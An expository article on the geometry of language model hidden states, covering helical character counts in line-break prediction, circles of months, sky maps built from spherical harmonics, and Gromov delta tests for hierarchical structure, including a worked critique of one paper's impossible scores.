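The line-break study in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* provides better evidence that a model uses the shape itself. Anthropic researchers gave text with a fixed line width to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where a line will end, the model has to count the characters in the line so far, compare the count with the width, and work out whether the next word fits.

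The researchers averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three. A linear probe can still predict the count very accurately, with an R² of 0.985.

Bending the line of counts into a curve that winds through six dimensions lets the model keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. If the counts lay along a straight line from the origin, the model would need either very long vectors for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbours. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would also keep them distinct, but it would take 150 dimensions. As a side effect of the bending, the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart and then rises again.

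Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, compare the character count with the line width. A head multiplies the two tokens' hidden states by learned matrices and takes the inner product of the results. The higher the inner product, the more the current token draws on the earlier one. Newline tokens represent the line width on a curve similar to the one for the character count. In some heads, called boundary heads, the matrices rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The inner product therefore peaks when only a few characters remain on the line. If the counts and widths lay on straight lines, the inner product would be the count times the width, which would keep rising with the count instead of peaking.

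One boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so its output alone doesn't distinguish them. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sums form an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. In later layers, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit in the remaining space from words that don't.

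Deleting the six directions made the model worse at predicting newlines but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. Swapping in the average hidden state from a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Similar interventions exist for weekdays, but here the researchers could also see the rotation in the model's weights.

### Why a circle forms

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle of months to how often words appear near each other. Their proofs concern word embeddings, an older and simpler technology that gives every word one fixed vector. For two words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them close together in a text, and let PᵢPⱼ be what it would be if the words were independent. The excess is

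Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

The excess for two words measures how much more often they appear together than chance predicts, and is zero if they appear together only as often as chance predicts. Training makes the inner product of two word vectors approximate the excess for those words, so the table of excesses determines the geometry of the vectors.

In English Wikipedia, the excess for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and March have about the same excess as June and August. Each row of the 12 × 12 table for the months is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sine and cosine waves.

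An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the excess is 1 for a month paired with itself and halves with each month of separation, and that we add the contributions from both directions round the year. The row for January then begins 1.00, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.07, 0.04, 0.03 and rises again through the same values. Karkada and colleagues also found a roughly exponential decline, except in the entries for a month with itself.

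Number the months from m = 0 for January to m = 11 for December, and multiply the table by the list of values cos(30° × m). The months d places ahead of m and d places behind it have the same weight, and their cosines add up to 2 cos(30° × m) cos(30° × d). The factor cos(30° × m) therefore comes out of the whole sum, and what remains is the same for every month:

1.00 + 2(0.50 cos 30° + 0.25 cos 60° + 0.13 cos 90° + 0.07 cos 120° + 0.04 cos 150°) − 0.03 ≈ 1.95

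Multiplying the table by the cosine wave gives the same wave times 1.95, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.95. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue. As in classical scaling, the coordinates are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, times the square roots of their eigenvalues. Counting January as 0, month m therefore lies at (0.57 cos(30° × m), 0.57 sin(30° × m)). January is at (0.57, 0), April at (0, 0.57) and July at (−0.57, 0), and the twelve months form a circle in calendar order.

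The table has ten other eigenvectors. One is constant, and subtracting the average removes it. The rest are faster waves with smaller eigenvalues, from 1.00 for the pair that completes two cycles a year down to 0.33 for the fastest. A plot of the top two components shows only the slowest wave, which forms the circle. A third component rises and falls twice a year, bending the loop into a saddle shape like the rim of a potato crisp.

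A flat plot of the circle can therefore mislead. In this example, the circle accounts for only 43 per cent of the spread among the months. Opposite months are 3.9 times as far apart as neighbouring months in the circle's plane, but only 1.4 times as far apart in all eleven dimensions. Anyone who tests distances has to decide whether to measure them between the full vectors or in the two-dimensional plot.

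The theory also explains some other shapes. Years do not repeat in a cycle, so their curve stays open. It has kinks at the two world wars because the many articles about those years disturb the regular pattern. "May" sits out of place among the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, this distortion fades if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. Nobody has proved that the theory holds for large language models, but Gemma 2 2B's representations of months and years closely match its predictions. The argument also extends to concepts with other symmetries, such as places on a map.

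### Removing the evidence

The circle doesn't come only from passages that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues set the excess co-occurrence for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. They then built 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest of the table, which covers 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, though the analysis left out "May".

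Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August", so months that occur near similar words get similar vectors. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months restored the months' order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

The circle also depends on the number of dimensions. If the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the zeros, and the circle would be lost. With fewer dimensions, they can capture only the largest patterns in the table. The season is one of these patterns because it affects so many words, so altering 144 entries barely changes it.

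Karkada and colleagues ran this test on word embeddings and did not retrain a language model on edited text. Still, the result shows that ordinary word statistics can produce a circle without calendar arithmetic. That may be why GPT-2 has circles for days and months but can't do such arithmetic.

### Scoring one shape against another

A plot can suggest a circle without showing that a circle fits better than a line or a set of clusters. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compare these candidates in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. Ordinary multidimensional scaling derives a map from the data, but their supervised version starts with a proposed map and tests whether the hidden states contain it.

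For dates, they give each day of the year a number from 0 to 1. If δ is the difference between two of these numbers, each candidate shape implies a distance:

- On a line, the distance is δ.
- On a circle, it is the chord 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)), which brings December back to January.
- On a semicircle, it is 2 sin(πδ/2), so the two ends stay apart.
- For clusters, it is 0 within a group and 1 between groups.

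There are also versions with logarithmic spacing. For each candidate, they fit a linear map from the hidden states to three dimensions that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. They then measure the stress on held-out examples. Control tests with shuffled labels gave high stress, so the method does not fit everything well.

Each prompt describes three people, for example by their birthdays, and ends with a question whose answer is one of their names. The researchers tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

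| Question about | Shape with the lowest stress | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Order of dates | Circle | 7 of 8 |
| Season of a date | Clusters | 8 of 8 |
| Warm or cold month | Clusters | 4 of 8 |
| Length of an event | Line, logarithmic spacing | 8 of 8 |
| Frequency of a habit | Line, logarithmic spacing | 8 of 8 |
| Year of a historical event | Semicircle | 6 of 8 |
| Time of day | Circle | 7 of 8 |
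| Part of the day | Clusters | 8 of 8 |

The shape that fits best depends on the question in the prompt as well as on the concept. In Llama 3.2 3B, the hidden states at the date itself formed a circle. At the end of the prompt, they formed a circle when the question was who was oldest, but clusters when it was who was born in summer. A claim about the shape of dates in a model therefore has to specify the prompt, the layer and the token.

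The scores of different shapes were often close, and Tiblias and colleagues had to resample the data 500 times to separate them. They suggest that a model may represent one concept with several shapes at once. The circle fitted times of day much worse than dates. The logarithmic spacing may come from the test itself, because the prompts used logarithmically spaced intervals.

The fitted linear map is another limitation because it can stretch some directions and ignore others. For example, it would turn an ellipse into a circle. If the circle fits best, that is good evidence that the dates wrap round in order, but weak evidence about the actual distances between them. Noise experiments do show that the directions matter to the model. Adding noise to two of them in Llama 3.2 3B lowered its accuracy, while adding noise to randomly chosen sets of fewer than 100 directions had no detectable effect.

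### Colours, sounds, feelings and tastes

Calendars are conventions that people write about constantly, but similar shapes also appear for things that a text-only model has never perceived. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave four text-only models short prompts about colours, musical tones, emotions and tastes. They wrote the colours as computer codes such as #9B081A and the tones as frequencies in hertz. At every layer, they calculated the cosine distances between the hidden states, used them to make a two-dimensional map and compared it with a map based on human ratings. They also ranked all pairs of items by distance in the model and in the human data and correlated the two rankings, which is a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA).

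Colours formed a circle much like the human colour wheel. The match was weak in the first layers, peaked in the early to middle layers and then faded, although in Qwen 3 4B it recovered briefly before fading again. Tones formed an arc from low to high, which was clearest in the middle layers. Emotions spread out by pleasantness and intensity, as they do in human ratings, and this arrangement lasted into the late layers. Tastes had a recognisable overall layout in the early layers, but the distances between individual pairs matched human data less well and the layout broke down quickly.

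*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for colour, in which agreement peaks in the early to intermediate layers and is lower at the end. Its explanation is that colour similarity is useful during processing, but training rewards only next-token prediction, so nothing preserves that similarity at the output. Agreement was also higher for descriptions that contained a basic colour term.

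Some of this structure may come from the way the prompts were written. A colour code states the amounts of red, green and blue, and frequencies are numbers, which models tend to place along curves anyway. However, the models seem to interpret the codes, since they completed the prompt for #9B081A with phrases such as "dark red" and "maroon". Each peak is also the best result from many layers, which somewhat inflates its height, but chance is unlikely to produce a smooth rise and fall across neighbouring layers.

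### From curves to surfaces

Months, weekdays, years, character counts and musical tones each vary along one dimension, so their shapes are curves, and we can't use them to test whether a model's intrinsic curvature is constant. This is true even of the loop of months, which follows the rim of a saddle, because no months lie on the surface inside the rim.

Emotions and colours can vary in more than one way, but Singh and Chopra drew their main maps in two flat dimensions and did not compare them with curved ones. Tiblias and colleagues compared surfaces for world cities and found that a sphere fitted better than a flat map in all three models they tried. This does not show that the curvature is the same everywhere, because the linear transformation they fitted would turn an ellipsoid into a sphere.

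## Do language models hold the night sky as a sphere?

Astronomers describe a position in the sky with two numbers, declination, which works like latitude, and right ascension, which works like longitude. The sky also surrounds the observer on every side, so an accurate map of it has to close up like a globe. The sky is therefore a better test of intrinsic curvature than months or years. Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported in *Sky sphere representation in language models* (July 2026) that most of the large open models they tested contain such a map.

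### Reading positions from hidden states

They chose 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 others such as the Andromeda Galaxy and the Pleiades. The position of a constellation was the centre of its area. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies nearby, such as "stargazers spot X right beside". None of the sentences mentioned coordinates. They ran the resulting 4,700 prompts through seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters and repeated the following steps at every layer:

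1. Take the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and find the principal components of the whole set.
2. Keep only the top four or eight components.
3. Leave out one object, and fit a linear regression from the components of the other objects to their true positions, written as points (x, y, z) on a sphere of radius 1.
4. Predict the position of the omitted object, and repeat for every object.

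In six of the seven models, the predictions explained up to 65–85 per cent of the variance in position, and the median error fell to between 12 and 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the predictions usually put an object in roughly the right part of the sky. The signal was faint and spread over many components in early layers, but deeper in the network it moved into the top eight components, often second only to a direction that separates stars from constellations.

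Prompt wording made a large difference. With generic prompts such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the top eight components contained almost no information about position, and the top 32 contained a weak signal that faded in later layers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also started with a more varied set of prompts and kept the kinds that worked best, so their scores reflect favourable conditions. The map seems to become prominent when the text is about neighbours in the sky, much as dates form a circle or clusters depending on the question.

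### Flat charts, star distances and cylinders

Catalogues list stars by right ascension and declination, so a model might have learned a flat chart with those two axes. Such a chart would put stars at right ascensions of 1 and 359 degrees at opposite edges, although they can be close together in the sky.

To look for the cut, Berdnikov and Liokumovich calculated the squared distance between every pair of objects in the top eight components. Squared distances add up across perpendicular directions, so they could fit this table as a weighted sum of five simpler tables, three for the sphere's coordinates and two for the chart's axes. The sphere's vertical coordinate is the sine of declination and almost identical to declination itself, so they set that pair aside and compared the rest. The sphere's other two coordinates had clearly positive weights, but right ascension's weight was zero or negative,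 which is strong evidence against the flat chart.

The paper also tested whether the models hold a three-dimensional map, with more distant stars farther from the centre. When the hidden states were projected into three dimensions, the correlations between a star's real distance and its distance from the centre of the map were weak and inconsistent. Only Llama 3.3 passed the 5 per cent significance level, and it did so narrowly. With seven models, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one would pass by luck. However, constellations did lie farther out than stars, so the points do not all sit on one perfect sphere.

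A cylinder is harder to rule out than a flat chart. Rolling up the chart so that right ascension runs around the tube removes the cut but adds no intrinsic curvature. For objects spread evenly over the sky, the cylinder's two horizontal coordinates each correlate at 0.96 with the sphere's, because the two shapes differ substantially only near the celestial poles. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not include a cylinder in their comparison.

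### The target is already a sphere

The regression predicts points on a sphere because its targets lie on one. Hidden states that lie on an ellipsoid or a more crumpled surface could give equally good predictions, as with the maps of world cities.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, demonstrate the problem with a simulation. They fed an untrained network inputs computed from positions in a flat square. A linear probe recovered the positions almost perfectly from the network's 1,024 outputs, yet position linearly explained only about a fifth of the variance in those outputs. When they plotted the largest direction that the probe ignored, the square had become a saddle. The probe decoded the positions accurately even though the network represented the flat square as curved, so accurate decoding of positions on a sphere would not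 by itself show that a network represents them as a sphere.

The distance analysis addresses part of this objection, because it uses distances between the hidden states themselves and finds that objects with more different sphere coordinates lie farther apart. But it fits a separate weight for each coordinate, and unequal weights describe an ellipsoid. It also uses straight-line distances instead of distances along the sphere's surface. The study gives good evidence that models arrange the sky in the right order all the way round, but much weaker evidence about the curvature of that arrangement.

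### Waves on a sphere

Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether word statistics could explain their map, as Karkada and colleagues had proposed for the months of the year. In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane generalized that theory and applied it to the sky in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*.

Their theory is about groups, which are sets of moves that can be combined and undone. The moves for months are shifts round the calendar, and the moves for the sky are rotations of the sphere. Storan and colleagues prove that if applying the same move to two words never changes their excess co-occurrence, the group determines the possible patterns for the coordinates of the word embeddings. The text determines only how strongly each pattern appears. The patterns for months are the sine and cosine waves that produce the circle.

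They also tested the theory on the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. The moves here are transposition, which shifts all the notes by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor. When they adjusted the co-occurrence table so that these moves left it exactly unchanged, it kept 82 per cent of its variation. The main predicted pattern was the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, and the actual chord embeddings matched it with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

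For the sky, the patterns are spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent on a sphere of sine waves on a circle. They come in blocks, numbered by degree:

- Degree 1 has three patterns, proportional to the coordinates x, y and z. Each is high on one side of the sphere and low on the other.
- Degree 2 has five patterns. One is 3z² − 1, which is high at both poles and low around the equator.
- Degree l has 2l + 1 patterns, which vary over shorter distances as l increases.

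Rotating the sphere turns each pattern into a mixture of patterns from the same block. So if the statistics are the same in every direction in the sky, all the patterns in a block must have the same weight.

To calculate the weights, let C(t) be the excess co-occurrence of two objects whose angle in the sky has cosine t. The weight of block l is

c_l = 2π ∫ C(t) P_l(t) dt, with t running from −1 to 1.

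P_l is a Legendre polynomial, with P₁(t) = t and P₂(t) = (3t² − 1)/2. Storan and colleagues write ½ instead of 2π because they average over the sphere rather than integrate over its area. Each coordinate of an object's embedding is √c_l times the value of one degree-l pattern at the object's position. The square of each pattern integrates to 1 over the unit sphere.

As an invented example, let C(t) = ((1 + t)/2)², which falls from 1 for objects in the same place to 0 for objects on opposite sides of the sky. The formula gives c₁ = 2.09, c₂ = 0.42 and zero for all higher weights. After subtracting the average, the embedding has 3 + 5 = 8 dimensions.

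*Classical Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (2022) shows that spherical harmonics are eigenfunctions for a family of distances on the sphere that depend only on the angle between two points, including arc length and chord length. Finding these harmonics in a model is therefore evidence of rotational symmetry, but the weights of the harmonics are needed to tell which distance the model uses.

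### Harmonic blocks in seven models

The proofs cover word embeddings, so it is a hypothesis that they also apply to a language model's hidden states. Storan and colleagues tested it on the hidden states that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released. They averaged each object's hidden states over the 25 prompts and used the inner products between these averages in place of the co-occurrence table. They then measured how much of the variation in the inner products depended on the angle between the objects in the sky, and which degree of harmonic best matched each component.

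| Model | Variation explained by sky angle | R² for decoding position | Blocks in order of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | 0.91 | Yes |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.48 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.24 | 0.84 | Borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.07 | 0.63 | No |

The decoding scores are higher than in the original study partly because the regression uses 16 components and is tested on the same objects it was fitted to.

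In Mistral Large 2, the first four components mostly matched the degree 1 harmonics, the next four mostly matched degree 2, and degree 3 appeared after that. Degree 1 took up four components instead of three because the distinction between stars and constellations was mixed into the first. After alignment, the objects' coordinates matched the degree 1 harmonics with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled. For degree 2, the similarities were 0.73 and 0.17.

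The degree 2 components are also evidence against the cylinder, because its coordinates contain only odd degrees when written as harmonics. The earlier distance analysis could not provide this evidence. But the rotational symmetry is only approximate. Even in Qwen3-235B, about 40 per cent of the variation in the inner products does not depend on the angle in the sky.

### Four old star guides

Storan and colleagues then looked for the same structure in text. They started with 24 public-domain astronomy books and kept those in which the excess co-occurrence of two objects correlated with the cosine of the angle between them. Four books passed at the 5 per cent level, compared with about one expected by chance. All four, including *Round the Year with the Stars* (1912), guide the reader around the sky. Together they contain only 131,000 tokens and mention 39 objects often enough to analyse.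 A sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large showed almost no correlation, partly because many star names have other meanings.

Embeddings made from the four books matched the degree 1 harmonics with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. The selection partly guarantees this result, because the degree 1 block corresponds exactly to a co-occurrence that rises with the cosine of the angle. The degree 2 match is a fairer test, and it was weak, with a similarity of 0.39, just above the 0.35 that 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded.

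The small amount of text may explain the weak match. In simulations based on the books' statistics, a collection 32 to 64 times as large matches degree 1 as well as Mistral Large 2 does. The experiment makes it plausible that models learn the map from this kind of writing, but nobody has tested this by training models with and without it.

### Why the curvature can still be constant

Storan and colleagues conclude that the representation consists of spherical harmonics and is "not a sphere". This is compatible with Berdnikov and Liokumovich's description, because a surface built from complete harmonic blocks has the same intrinsic curvature everywhere, even though it is not a round ball in three dimensions.

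The derivation uses an identity that Feng and Adler (2017), in *Critical radius and supremum of random spherical harmonics*, apply to a single block. Take two objects separated by an angle θ, multiply their values for each degree-l pattern, and add up the products. The sum is (2l + 1)/(4π) × P_l(cos θ), which depends only on the angle. The squared chord between the two embedded objects is therefore

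chord² = Σ c_l × (2l + 1)/(2π) × [1 − P_l(cos θ)].

For a small angle, P_l(cos θ) is approximately 1 − l(l + 1)θ²/4. Substituting this gives

chord² ≈ Sθ², where S = Σ c_l × l(l + 1)(2l + 1)/(8π).

A chord and its arc are nearly equal in length over short distances. A short step across the sky therefore becomes a step √S times as long in the embedding, regardless of its starting point or direction. This means the embedding's metric is S times that of the unit sphere, so the surface has the intrinsic geometry of a sphere of radius √S, with constant curvature K = 1/S.

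We can check the formula at degree 1, where the three patterns are √(3/(4π)) times x, y and z. With weight c₁, the objects therefore lie on an ordinary sphere whose squared radius is 3c₁/(4π). The formula gives the same value, c₁ × 1 × 2 × 3/(8π).

With more than one block, the contributions add up. *Common-Source Assembly for Spherical Minimal Immersions* (Zhang, 2026) works through a case in which degrees 1 and 2, mixed in equal parts, give exactly twice the metric of the unit sphere. In the invented example above, each block contributes 0.5, so S = 1 and K = 1. Small triangles and circles on that surface in eight-dimensional space have the same measurements as on a unit sphere. The chords are shorter, because the surface bends through the extra dimensions without stretching, as paper does when rolled. Opposite points are 1.41 apart instead of 2, and points 90 degrees apart in the sky are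 1.22 apart instead of 1.41.

Extra dimensions are therefore not evidence against a sphere. Kroshnin, Stepanov and Trevisan (2022), in *Infinite multidimensional scaling for metric measure spaces*, prove that classical scaling of the arc distances on a perfect sphere produces a map with infinitely many dimensions. That map does not preserve the original distances, and the derivation excludes it. With infinitely many blocks, the weights must fall fast enough for S to be finite. The embedding also needs some odd degrees, because even degrees alone put opposite points of the sky in the same place, as Feng and Adler show.

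The result requires exact rotational symmetry and complete blocks. Removing just the pattern 3z² − 1 from the invented example makes the curvature uneven, with values of −0.5 at the poles, 1.6 at a declination of 45 degrees and 1 at the equator. A complete degree 2 block has five components, but in Mistral Large 2 only four components mostly matched degree 2 before degree 3 appeared. An analysis that keeps the top eight components could therefore include only part of a block and change the curvature it was meant to study. The derivation shows that constant curvature is compatible with the harmonic pattern, but neither study estimated K for a real model.

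### Coordinates a model can state

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the weakest map of the sky in its hidden states, but when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it directly for right ascension and declination, it placed over 70 per cent of the objects within one degree. The other models that can reason before answering did similarly well. Decoding positions from hidden states was much less accurate, with best median errors of 12 to 21 degrees.

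The two tests differ in ways that could explain part of the gap. The direct questions covered about 100 stars and other objects, but no constellations, and the models could reason before they answered. For decoding, the models only continued an unfinished sentence, without reasoning first. The decoding prompts also left out the special message format that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on, but using that format made decoding even worse.

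Accurate answers are poor evidence of a sky map in the leading components. A model could recall a star's coordinates as digits from a catalogue, without using the star's position relative to others. The decoded map is also too coarse to produce answers accurate to one degree, although finer information could lie in components that the regression left out. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the models use the map for.

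## Do models store hierarchies in negatively curved space?

Much of what models represent is hierarchical. For example, a corgi is a dog and a dog is an animal, and Osaka is in Japan, which is in Asia. A hierarchy can be drawn as a tree, and trees fit well in hyperbolic space, which is negatively curved. Researchers have therefore looked for hyperbolic geometry in ordinary language models, and have also built models whose outputs lie in hyperbolic space by design.

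### Room for branches

A tree in which every branch has length 1 and splits in two has 1,024 tips after ten splits, each 10 steps from the root. On a flat plane, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63, so tips spaced evenly around it would be about 0.06 apart, although even the closest tips are 2 apart along the tree. In the hyperbolic plane with K = −1, the same radius gives a circumference of about 69,000, or about 68 units of circumference for each tip.

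Shortest routes in hyperbolic space also resemble those in a tree, where the only way from one main branch to another is through the root. On a flat plane, two points that lie 5 from the centre in perpendicular directions are 7.07 apart in a straight line. In the hyperbolic plane they are 9.31 apart, which is close to the length of a route through the centre, 10.

This advantage matters most in two or three dimensions, because a flat space with thousands of dimensions also has plenty of room. Suppose each edge of a tree is a step of length one in its own perpendicular direction, and each item sits at the sum of the steps on its path from the root. Two items then differ by exactly the edges between them, so their squared straight-line distance is the number of those edges. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates could therefore hold a tree of 4,096 edges without any negative curvature. *The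 Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) also finds that hierarchically related concepts are orthogonal in a precise sense.

### Gromov's four-point test

The usual test for tree-like distances comes from the mathematician Mikhail Gromov. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each way, add the distance within one pair to the distance within the other. Delta is half the gap between the two largest sums:

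δ = ½ × (largest sum − second-largest sum)

In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. For example, suppose a and b hang from one end of a branch of length 2, and c and d from the other end, each on a twig of length 1. a and b are 2 apart, c and d are 2 apart, and every other pair is 4 apart. The three sums are 4, 8 and 8, so δ = 0. The last two match because both pairings cross the middle branch twice. In a flat square with sides of 1, each pair of opposite sides adds up to 2 and the diagonals add up to 2.83, so δ = 0.41.

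The delta of a larger set is the largest delta among all its groups of four points. Researchers usually estimate it from a sample, then divide it by the set's diameter, the largest distance between any two points, so the result doesn't depend on the unit of length. For the square, the result is 0.41/1.41 = 0.29.

The square's delta grows in proportion to its size. *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the hyperbolic plane with K = −1, delta never exceeds 0.88, however far apart the points are. Widely spread points in hyperbolic space therefore have a delta close to zero relative to their diameter, as points in a tree do.

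A low score does not establish a hierarchy, because equally distant points also score zero. Random points in 4,096 dimensions have no structure but are all nearly the same distance apart, so the average delta of a group of four is only about 0.005 of the diameter.

A low delta score also doesn't establish negative curvature, even when the hierarchy is real. Suppose dog and wolf are 1 apart, oak and pine are 1 apart, and each animal is 2 from each plant. Delta is zero, but the four points fit exactly in ordinary flat three-dimensional space, at the ends of two perpendicular segments whose midpoints are 1.87 apart. A lopsided tree with long and short branches also scores zero, so a low score isn't evidence that curvature is constant.

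### An atlas of hidden states

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest application of this test to language models. It covers ten open-weight Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from MATH500 (mathematics problems), HumanEval (programming tasks), WinoGrande (sentences with ambiguous pronouns) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

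For each prompt and layer, the researchers took the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens, sampled 2,000 groups of four and divided delta by the largest distance. This gave 818,904 measurements. Each measurement uses tokens from a single text, so a tree-like result would reflect relations within that text, such as its grammar or the nesting of its code. It would not show how the model arranges concepts in a hierarchy, such as dogs under animals.

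The table gives the median scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, and for a version that its developers trained further on code.

| Dataset | Base, input embeddings | Base, middle layers | Base, final layer | Coder, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 | 0.474 |
| HumanEval | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 | 0.438 |
| WinoGrande | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 | 0.484 |
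| TruthfulQA | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 | 0.472 |

The final layer scored lower than the middle layers in every combination of model and dataset, and Yang and colleagues interpret a lower score as a more tree-like structure. They suggest that middle layers have to represent word identity, grammar and context at once, and that final layers compress this into the information needed for the next prediction. Model size had little consistent effect.

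Programming prompts had the highest final-layer score in the base model and the lowest in the coder model. In a follow-up with 50 of these prompts, the researchers also measured the code each model generated. The coder model scored lower in 45 of the 50 cases, and the contrast remained when they used cosine distance or rescaled all hidden states to the same length. They conclude that training on code makes the distances between hidden states more tree-like for code.

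### Scores above the ceiling

The paper's formula cannot produce the printed scores. To see why, for any four points, let p and q be the two distances in the largest sum, with p ≥ q, and let M be the second-largest sum.

Two detours connect the ends of p, one through each end of q. By the triangle inequality, each detour is at least p long. Together they use each of the four other distances once, and those distances add up to at most 2M, so p is at most M. The gap p + q − M is then at most q, and δ is at most q/2. Therefore, no set of distances can score above 1/2. Four points equally spaced around a sphere's equator reach this limit when distances are measured along the surface.

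Yang and colleagues used straight-line distances, which have a lower ceiling. Ptolemy's inequality applies to any four points in flat space, in any number of dimensions. It limits the product pq to at most the sum of the products of the distances in the other two pairings. Two numbers that add up to at most M have a product of at most M²/4, so

pq ≤ M²/4 + M²/4 = M²/2.

It follows that M ≥ √(2pq), and therefore

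2δ ≤ p + q − √(2pq).

If p and q both equal the diameter D, this gives δ ≤ (1 − 1/√2)D, or about 0.293D, which the square attains. No other values of p and q allow a larger δ. When q is at least half of p, the right-hand side grows with q, so it is largest when q equals p. When q is less than half of p, the earlier bound of q/2 keeps δ below D/4.

Every median in the atlas is above 0.293, and the lowest is 0.310. The middle-layer medians are also above 1/2, the limit for distances of any kind. On MATH500, the drop from the middle to the final layer is 0.446 before rounding, which is larger than the whole range of possible scores.

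A different scaling convention explains only part of the excess. Khrulkov and colleagues divide 2δ by the diameter, so that scores run from 0 to 1, and later papers often follow them. Doubling raises the maximum for straight-line distances to 0.586. The Llama models' final-layer scores would then be possible, but the middle-layer scores would still be too high, as would the Qwen base model's final-layer scores on three of the four datasets. Sampling can't explain the excess either, because missing some groups of four points can only lower the largest delta. The paper does not link to code, and readers can't trace the error from the text alone.

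If every printed score were the true score multiplied by the same number, which would have to be at least 3.4, the layers would still be in the right order. But the middle-layer scores look more like a quantity that has hit a cap at 1, since half of them fall between 0.995 and 0.996 on most of the datasets. Neither convention has a cap at 1 for straight-line distances.

A correct calculation could reverse the order. In many transformers, the first token's hidden state becomes far longer than the others in the middle layers, so it lies far from all the other tokens and sets the diameter. Since δ is at most q/2, and the pairing that includes the first token also includes a short distance between two other tokens, the score in those layers should be close to 0, not close to 1. The atlas still provides evidence that distances among tokens differ between middle and final layers, and between the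 base and coder models. But it will remain unclear whether its lower scores mean more tree-like distances until someone recomputes them.

The lower ceiling also affects how to read earlier results. Khrulkov and colleagues measured straight-line distances between features from image-recognition networks and got doubled scores of 0.17 to 0.26. They considered these scores strongly hyperbolic because they are much closer to 0 than to 1. But the highest possible score was 0.586, and bunched distances alone would lower the scores. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) similarly treats an average of about 0.3 for text embeddings as tree-like.

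Scores also depend on whether a study reports the average or the largest delta. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the test to a table of distances between whole models and reports a mean delta of 0.015 but a maximum of 0.12 to 0.16. These distances are averages of squared quantities, so the paper presents the result as a description, not as a formal measure of hyperbolicity.

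### Family trees as cones

Another approach looks for a particular arrangement of a hierarchy and then tests whether the model uses it. In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) trained small networks to predict who descends from whom in the Kennedy family. The networks learned two coordinates for each person. In many of the networks, each person's descendants all lay within a cone that started at that person's point, and every cone opened in the same direction.

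A transformation makes the edges of the cone horizontal and vertical, so that person j is a descendant of person i if both of j's coordinates are lower than i's. Of 200 networks with different random starting values, 123 learned the Kennedy tree perfectly, and 57 of these matched this rule with at least 99 per cent accuracy.

Two coordinates are enough to represent any tree. The first is a person's position in a list made by walking down the tree and taking the branches from left to right. The second is their position in a list made by taking the branches from right to left. A person comes after their ancestors in both lists, while two people on separate branches appear in opposite orders. Only the order of the coordinates matters, so stretching either axis unevenly would change the distances but not who descends from whom. A cone of this kind therefore represents a hierarchy in a flat plane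 and provides no evidence about curvature.

The revised version of the paper, *Investigating Representation Universality*, applies the idea to language models. The researchers gave five models invented family histories and asked them how the family members were related. They trained a "cone probe" to find a part of the hidden state in which the family members form such a tree. When they replaced activations from one run with those from a run on a different family tree, the models' answers changed accordingly.

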